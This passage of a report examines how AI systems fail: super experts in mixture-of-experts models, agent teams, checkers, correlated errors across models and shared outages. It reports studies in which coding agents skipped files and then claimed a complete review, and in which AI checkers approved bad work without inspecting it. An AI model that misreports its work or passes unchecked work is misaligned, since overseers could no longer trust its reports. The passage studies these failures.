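| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, direct | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4% | 4.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

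On one set of mathematics problems, the damaged reasoning models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit.

Random testing would probably miss this weakness, because removing three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts at random would remove at least one super expert only about once in 680 attempts.

In an independent check, *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) found the same two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing them lowered performance on a set of nine tests by 8.9 percentage points, while removing half of all the experts by a careful method lowered it by only 6.0. But the paper found no super experts in two other models, OLMoE and Moonlight.

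They also found that an engineer could cause this damage by accident. One method of shrinking a model deletes the experts that process the fewest tokens, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it deleted a super expert. Keeping that one expert closed 91% of the gap between this method and a better one in one run, and 83% in another. Aleksandrov and colleagues likewise found that models adapted to a task could depend on experts they rarely used.

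### Why so much depends on so little

Super weights and super experts both produce *massive activations*. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes these as a few values, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They change little from one input to another and work like fixed settings.

One function of massive activations seems to be steadying attention. When an attention unit processes a token, it divides all its attention among that token and earlier ones, even if none is relevant. Massive activations make the first token attract most of the attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

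Suppose a unit gives ten irrelevant tokens a score of 0 and the first token a score of 5. Attention is proportional to e^score, so the first token gets 94% and the other ten share 6%. If the first token's score falls to 0, the irrelevant tokens share 91%, and the unit mixes about 14 times as much irrelevant information into its result.

Experiments support this explanation. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by about 90% or more in the layers they measured. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that preventing massive activations in a Llama 3 model also prevented attention sinks. In *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026), hiding the sink from later tokens made Qwen3-30B-A3B far worse at predicting correct answers, while hiding a random token did no harm.

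Attention sinks don't explain all of the damage. Hiding the sink did much less harm to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although that model also depends on its super experts. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation the weight normally produces, the model regained only about 42% of the accuracy it had lost.

### Whether training or design can remove the dependence

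Ordinary further training does not seem to reduce this fragility. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same positions after developers trained models to follow instructions, and Su and colleagues found the same for super experts. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a common method, its super weights changed by only 0.03% on average.

Changing a model's design can have more effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form if engineers build adjustable biases into the attention mechanism, because these biases do the same job. Another change suppresses massive activations but leaves attention sinks in place. Such changes are of practical interest to engineers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that very large values cause problems when models run or train with low-precision numbers.

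A model without massive activations could still have other critical parts, such as its first layer. Researchers would have to repeat the removal experiments on the redesigned models to find out.

Good performance does not seem to require super experts. Moonlight has the same number of experts per layer as DeepSeek-V2-Lite and no super experts, yet Ali and colleagues measured an average score of 71.5% for Moonlight and 67.2% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite before removing anything. The models also differ in training, so this comparison can't establish whether avoiding super experts lowers performance.

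Specialization might contribute to the dependence. The company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reports super weights in only one of four mixture-of-experts models, a version of Qwen3. Wesel suggests, but did not test, that this model's training method lets experts specialize more, so fewer parts can replace one another. Specialized experts cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-7B has a super weight but no separate experts.

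Engineers can also specialize parts of a model without making the rest depend on them. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers moved hazardous biological knowledge into a removable set of experts in a Qwen3.5 model. Removing those experts cut the model's score on a test of that knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

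### What this means for generalists

These models are robust yet fragile in that they tolerate most removals but fail badly after a few particular ones. The cause differs from that in highly optimized tolerance (HOT), because developers do not usually optimize a model to withstand the loss of its parts. *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, so this tolerance seems to be a by-product of training.

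Damage to stored weights is also rare in normal use, and an operator can replace a corrupted file with a good copy. Damage is more likely to come from a deliberate change, such as shrinking the model to save money. But even a simple test of the model's writing would probably reveal damage as severe as a missing super weight, because super weights affect nearly every response. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried.

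These experiments show what happens after someone removes part of a model or blocks its effect. This is different from a rare input exposing a hidden weakness, and none of the experiments shows that an ordinary request can make an undamaged model collapse.

A super weight is one more reason a generalist might fail completely, a possibility the ten-unit example already includes. Super weights do not make one generalist depend on another. Replacing a generalist with ten specialized language models would not remove the problem, because each specialist might have its own super weights.

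A team also adds dependencies between models. Training adjusts the parts of a single model together over huge amounts of text, but agents built from separately trained models may have had little training as a team.

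## Experiments on teams of specialized AI agents

Experiments on agent teams come closest to testing how specialization changes the way AI systems fail, because researchers can give the same task to a team and to a single agent. In these experiments too, most of the specialists are general models with different instructions.

### When a team does better than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement a similar computing budget. In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralized* team, the agents debate with one another. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately, and a final step combines their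 answers without comparing them. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other directly.

| Tasks | One agent succeeds | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
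| Average of all six sets | 46.6% | 46.3% | 47.7% |

Teams did best on tasks whose parts depended least on one another. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulatory news and operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. A team used separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages but no useful information. Independent teams did worst there, succeeding on 17% of tasks.

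The study's most robust statistical result is that adding agents helps less as the single agent gets better, and tends to lower performance once that agent alone succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If this threshold holds as models improve, adding agents will help on fewer and fewer tasks.

This study's much-quoted error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralized teams, estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. By Kim and colleagues' count of failed tasks, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents make independent errors and any error spoils the result, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent, so a team of four could not fail 17 times as often.

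Later comparisons mostly show no general advantage for teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams when both were allowed the same number of reasoning tokens. *PACE* (2026) cites a study of 23 models and 5,500 runs in which debate often did no better than a simple majority vote with equal resources. In *TeamBench* (2026), a full team gained 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where a single agent scored lowest, but on tasks where the single agent scored at least 90%, edits by the team's checker lowered the score by about 10 points.

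Giving agents roles divides the work among them. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role instructions from teams solving mathematics problems but kept the same agents, order of turns and budget. Without roles, every agent offered its own final answer in at least 84.6% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% with roles. The instructions for the teams without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, so removing the roles may not explain the whole difference. The teams with roles did not produce better first answers than the teams without them.

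A specialist can also make results worse if the agent in charge relies on it too much. In one test from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents could answer astronomy questions themselves or use AstroSage, a specialist model that was weaker than their own general model. They used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, and their accuracy stayed close to the specialist's.

These results support the claim that specialization makes everyday failures rarer, but only for tasks that split into fairly separate parts. For tightly linked tasks, specialization often makes everyday failures more common, so there is no gain to offset larger losses from rare failures.

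### Where team failures begin

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Those rates belong to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and say little about current ones. The types of failure may last longer. The taxonomy has 14, in three groups:

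- System design accounts for 44.2% of failures. Examples are an agent that disobeys its instructions or repeats a step.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, as when an agent restarts a conversation and loses what the others had established.
- Weak or missing verification accounts for the other 23.5%.

About a third of the recorded failures arose in interactions between agents. A single agent can also repeat a step or skip a check, and the classification does not show how many of these failures one would have avoided.

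The taxonomy also misses much of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers reported on GitHub while building and maintaining agent systems, and 63% were of types the taxonomy doesn't include. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that can arise only when agents act for different people or hold private information.

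Many errors do not individually determine whether a run succeeds or fails. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) found 3,044 such errors in 1,828 runs, and 54% of the successful runs contained at least one. An AI judge labelled the errors, and two people who audited a sample of 73 both accepted 64 of them.

| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent that made it fixed it or found a way around it | 34.6% |
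| An orchestrator redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 1.4% |
| It spread without repair | 17.6% |
| Other, such as an abandoned or harmless action | 36.6% |

Agents recovered from their own errors about three times as often as the rest of the team fixed them, and fixes by ordinary teammates were very rare. Most of the error tolerance therefore came from abilities that a single agent also has.

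The successful runs contained 225 of these errors, and 51 of them spread without repair. An operator who counts only completed tasks would not notice them, but they can still matter under other conditions. When the researchers replayed failed runs with one error corrected, the correction raised the share of runs rescued by 23 to 46 percentage points over a plain replay in four of seven set-ups, and made no clear difference in the other three. *MASIF* leaves out errors that decided a failure alone, so its table cannot show how often a team catches errors in general.

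### One faulty agent or one faulty input

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of a team unreliable without telling the others. They tested six systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in groups where all agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes work to the next.

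The researchers attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a senior agent who sees several answers to the same subtask. A hierarchy whose members each did a different subtask would lack this overlap between workers. The comparison may also exaggerate the differences between structures, because both hierarchies attempted all four kinds of task, while one of the two chains and one of the two fully connected groups did only programming, which suffered most from faults.

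*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of a factual error in one agent's input with those of an error in the input that all the agents share. The teams answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The experiment used three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and six team arrangements, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies.

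Averaged over the six arrangements, an error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The loss also depended on the arrangement. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

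These results show that a team can tolerate an error in one agent and still be very vulnerable to an error that its agents share. A developer who tests a team by breaking one agent at a time would see only the small losses. The results do not show that teams are worse than generalists, because a false input would also hurt a lone agent.

Yu, Lu and colleagues also predicted fairly well which teams would spread errors most. They measured how each agent changed an error it received, then combined these measurements along the team's connections. The predicted ranking correlated with the observed one at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections. They predicted the size of the effect less reliably than the ranking.

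Errors can shrink or grow as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed false claims through chains of three agents that refined one another's text. The score for false content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, with a small loss of quality. But *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that small errors could grow into a wrong final result in several major frameworks. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent editing text rereads what it receives, while an agent writing code from a plan takes the plan as given.

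A good specialist can also score poorly because of failures by the agents it depends on. In simulated office work, *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that the specialist in charge of a company's knowledge base had the lowest scores, partly because it often came last in the workflow. Earlier agents had left out the hand-off, passed on incomplete instructions or tried to do its job themselves. Replacing that specialist with a better model would not fix those failures.

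### What a checker adds, and a blind spot it may share

A common remedy is to have one agent check another's work. How much this helps depends on which errors the checker misses.

Suppose a company sends jobs through a chain of five agents. Each agent introduces an error into 2% of jobs, and any error that remains spoils the job. Without a checker, 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% of jobs go wrong. If a checker reviews every agent's output and removes 80% of the errors, each step leaves an error in 0.4% of jobs, and 1 − 0.996^5 = 2.0% of jobs go wrong.

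Suppose the checker runs on the same model as the workers and cannot detect half of their errors, though it still removes 80% of the rest. The error rate per step is then 1% + 0.2% = 1.2%, and 5.9% of jobs go wrong.

So far the errors have fallen on jobs at random, but a shared blind spot can affect many jobs at once. In the last version, the workers and the checker all misread an unusual date format, and this is the only error the checker doesn't remove. On one day in 50, every job arrives in that format.

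| Checker | Average share of jobs that go wrong | Bad jobs on an ordinary day | Bad jobs on the worst day in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 96 | About 115 |
| Misses a random fifth of errors | 2.0% | 20 | About 30 |
| Blind to half of the errors, which are scattered | 5.9% | 59 | About 75 |
| Blind to one flaw that affects every job at once | 2.0% | 0 | 1,000 |

The second and fourth checkers have the same average, but with the fourth, the company usually goes weeks without a bad job and then loses a whole day's work. This robust-yet-fragile pattern, in which failures are rare but very large, comes from the shared model. A single general model that checked its own work would fail in the same way.

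Where the checks happen also matters. In the mathematical model in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), an agent's check can catch errors in the work it receives but not errors the agent then makes. If the five agents in the example check only what they receive, nobody checks the last agent's work, and 3.6% of jobs go wrong instead of 2.0%. Even if those checks were perfect, the last agent's own errors would still affect 2% of jobs. The model assumes independent failures, so it does not cover the shared blind spot.

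Detecting an error also doesn't guarantee that it gets repaired. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carried out tasks by typing commands. The agents tried to check their finished work in 99.5% of cases, but they missed many errors and repaired only 49% of those they detected. In the example, if a checker detects 80% of errors but only half of those are repaired, 5.9% of jobs go wrong, the same share as with the checker that cannot detect half of the errors.

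Tests suggest that AI checkers miss errors in systematic ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents received faulty results from their software tools. They flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The paper also cites a finding that, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review. In 80% of the runs with skipped files, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

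In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI checkers reviewed files of evidence about changes to computer networks. Researchers had put one visible defect into each of 24 files, such as an outdated record or an observation that a later one contradicted. The checkers ran on different OpenAI models, but both accepted all 24 files, so the second checker added no protection. A simple program with fixed rules rejected all 24 and accepted all six sound files. The researchers had written its rules for the four kinds of defect in these files, so it would probably miss other kinds.

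*TeamBench* examined 384 cases in which a checker approved bad work. Some checkers never inspected the evidence, some repeated the worker's claim that the job was complete, and others began editing the work instead of judging it. The first two failures leave the work effectively unchecked, and they would be hard to notice in a team that usually gets things right.

Checking can still work well in favourable conditions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues added an agent that reviewed messages and told the others to challenge what they received. In the two most vulnerable systems, this recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost because of the faulty agent.

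### Teams of different models

Using different models for different agents might remove shared blind spots, but agents that behave differently can also find it harder to work together. The 2026 results are mixed.

| Study | Comparison | Result for mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* | Best team of identical models, on 500 questions about images | 72.4% against 70.2% |
| *AgentFugue* | The same team before each new model joined | Better with each addition |
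| *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* | Average of the same models in identical teams | 3.3 points lower on coordination |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Best team of identical small models | Worse in 6 of 8 cases |

The gain in *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) is only 11 questions out of 500. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents shared notes on long tasks, and the improvement could be due to each added model's ability as much as to the variety of models. All six mixed teams in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) coordinated less well. Most did better on the parts of the task that needed no coordination, so five of the six finished with nearly the same total.

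Working with a weaker model can make a stronger one perform worse. In the worst result in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters debated hard arithmetic problems and got 33.7% right, while copies of the stronger model debating among themselves got 58.8%. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher.

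The economic case for mixing models is clearer. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that teams using different models for planning and execution consistently gave the best accuracy for their cost. These teams save money by giving each model the job it suits, but like the cross-feeding bacteria, they depend on every member. In debating teams, all the agents do the same job and can correct one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that answers were less correlated in debating teams of different models than in teams of identical ones, though still far from independent.

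### Whether large failures are more common than expected

Almost none of these experiments can answer the question about rare, very large failures. They score each task as a success or failure, or with a number between 0 and 100, so the scores can't record one failure as a thousand times worse than another. The experiments are also small. For example, Kim and colleagues tested each arrangement on 20 to 100 tasks from each set, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100.

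*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) comes closest to providing a size distribution. Venkatesh and Cui ran teams of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning and reasoning tasks, using the same model for every agent within a run, and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. They grouped these into cascades, each containing all the delegations, revisions, contradictions and mergers that followed from one initial claim.

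The sizes of these cascades had a heavy tail. Over a middle range, they followed a power law in which cascades at least ten times as large were about 17 times rarer. Above that range, cascades were rarer than the power law predicts, probably because agents have limited memory and computing budgets. The largest cascade contained 1,320 events. Doubling the number of agents made the largest cascade about 80% bigger.

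The size of a cascade measures how active the agents were. A long cascade might be a productive division of a hard problem, and a failed task counts as one failure whether the agents exchanged 50 messages or 1,000. Activity was still somewhat related to failure, since tasks went best at moderate levels of activity and 68% of runs in the most active range failed. Venkatesh and Cui attribute this to an imbalance in large cascades, where agents kept delegating and contradicting one another but seldom merged their results. Hard tasks may also cause both more activity and more failures. However, prompting agents to merge results when disagreements piled up raised success rates, most of all where the imbalance was worst, which supports Venkatesh and Cui's explanation.

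Their study therefore shows a heavy tail in the work that agent teams generate, which has a financial cost, but does not show one in the harm they do. It also has no single-agent baseline. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined extreme events in simulated populations of agents and traced most of the risk to a small number of them, but it also did not compare populations of specialists and generalists.

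Records from real use could fill the gap, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* noted in August 2025 that little such data existed, partly because companies worry about their reputations. A direct test would have a team and a single agent each run the same simulated business for thousands of days, with mistakes carrying over from one day to the next, and would record the losses from each failure.

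## Whether separate generalist AI systems fail separately

In the ten-unit example, ten independent generalists lose all their output on one day in 10^20, while ten copies with a shared flaw lose it on one day in 100. AI systems from different companies fall somewhere between these cases, and the protection they offer depends on how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

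Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, that answer is almost never wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

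The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Inputs expected if failures were independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | 127 | 1,255 |
| At least three | Fewer than 1 | 704 |
| At least four | About 0.001 | 361 |

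The figure of 127 comes from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and the other two expected values follow from the programs' individual failure rates. Assuming that the programs fail independently leads to a greater error when more of them fail together. It underestimates joint failures of two or more programs by a factor of ten, and those of four or more by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

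About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults they first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. Programs could also fail together when the same unusual input exposed different mistakes in each.

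Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the results on casual development methods, inadequate testing and a task too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They found no sign that the critics had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, using programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also found that failures were not independent.

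Voting among groups of three programs still reduced failures, from about 70 inputs in 100,000 for a single program to about 4. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot show that very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion uses, and nobody can run enough tests to check that rate.

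### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models running in five coding tools, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those did not fail on any of a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

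Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the maximum from 10,469 to 419. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. The remaining groups failed on an average of 416 inputs, almost the maximum, which suggests that most of them had the same flaw. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared.

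In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%.

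Programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on typical inputs. The average overlap score rose from 2.04 to 3.39, where zero means independence. Much of this increase may be an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as typical ones.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

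Two models that are both usually right will often agree, so researchers need to separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

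Pairs from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated relationship.

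Accurate models may agree more partly because the questions they still get wrong have one especially tempting wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether difficulty explained a similar trend. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

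Chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Suppose each gets 80% of four-option questions right. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

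Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity increased with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the others, so question difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

When AI models judge one another's answers, they also tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this pattern across nine judges, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model's answers as 71% correct and a Llama model's as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

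### What newer studies add

Estimates from 2026 of how strongly different models' errors correlate vary widely with the task and the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. The human figure comes from different questions, though, and a surprising event makes even independent forecasters err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in small models' rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Using different models therefore reduced the shared error, but much of it remained.

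Some pairs of models are much less alike in their errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. A buyer therefore cannot judge how similar two models' errors are just from knowing that they have different makers or that most models are alike.

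Even modest correlations greatly reduce the value of adding more models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

At this correlation, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (10 / 2.89), and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five.

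Accuracy matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept

*p*² + correlation × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At these correlations, both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively, so choosing the second model from another family would reduce shared mistakes by about a fifth. Using two models from the same family that each accept only 5% of false claims would reduce them by more than half, to 2.0%.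 In the experiment itself, using different families made little difference, and with one of the two methods for reading verdicts, it made shared mistakes slightly more common.

### Why pairs do not reveal the worst case

All these correlations describe pairs of models, but rare, very large failures depend on whether many models fail at once. Suppose three models answer 100 questions, each gets 10 wrong, and each pair is wrong together on four.

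| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all three get wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Questions exactly two get wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Questions only one gets wrong | 18 | 6 |

The models have the same accuracy and pairwise correlations in both cases, but they all fail on the same question only in case A. A majority vote gives 12 wrong answers in case B and four in case A, but no way of choosing among the models' answers would get those four questions right.

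Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including several leading models available in June 2026, all failed on the same problem. They did so on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. As with the 1986 programs, calculations that worked well enough for pairs underestimated the largest joint failures, although the gap was much smaller here. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model, so a few such mistakes could account for part of the gap.

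### When everyone uses a better algorithm

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces.

Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one applicant is far better than the rest. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiter recognizes the best applicant 80% of the time and otherwise ranks her last. An algorithm recognizes her 90% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

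| Method used | First firm's chance of hiring her | Second firm's chance | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

If both firms use recruiters, she is missed only when both recruiters make a mistake, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, a single mistake makes both firms miss her. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm. Its chance of hiring her rises from 48% to 54% if the other firm uses a recruiter, and from 44% to 45% if the other uses the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up worse off than when they used recruiters. Like the supply chains that stop at the edge of collapse, this outcome comes from separate owners each making a sensible choice. It happens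 only if the algorithm is just moderately better than the recruiters. If the algorithm recognized her 97% of the time, the firms would do better sharing it than using two recruiters.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the theory by having language models rank real résumés for simulated firms. Collectively, the firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those recent models were more alike than models picked at random, but in this comparison accuracy mattered more than diversity.

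Shared models also concentrate rejections on the same people. If 20 firms each independently interview a quarter of the applicants, 0.75^20 = 0.3% of applicants get no interviews. If all the firms use the same model for the same job, 75% get none. When firms used different language models, about 20% got none. The total number of rejections is the same in all three cases. Some applicants may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuitable for the job.

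### When AI services stop together

Outages depend on servers, networks and software updates, so models that give the same wrong answers do not necessarily go offline together. Even two very similar models can offer good protection against downtime if their providers share little equipment. Running two models in the same data centre offers little protection, however different they are.

As in the ten-unit example, a small shared weakness can account for most joint failures. Suppose two AI services are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they share, both are down at once for more than four hours a year. The AWS outage of October 2025 is an example of a long failure at such a provider.

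One AI service can also overload another without sharing any equipment. If two services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and all of one service's customers switch to the other during an outage, the second service receives 40% more work than it can handle. The same mechanism spread the Microsoft outage of November 2026 between gateway servers. Customers can limit the risk by paying to reserve capacity with the second provider.

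Overlapping outages of AI services, like the cluster of outages in November 2026, may be coincidental. If five services each have 50 two-hour outages a year at random times, two of them will be down at once about 11 times a year. To distinguish chance from a shared cause or a cascade, investigators need the providers' accounts of what failed and when, and traffic records that show whether customers moved between services.

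### How much protection diversity gives

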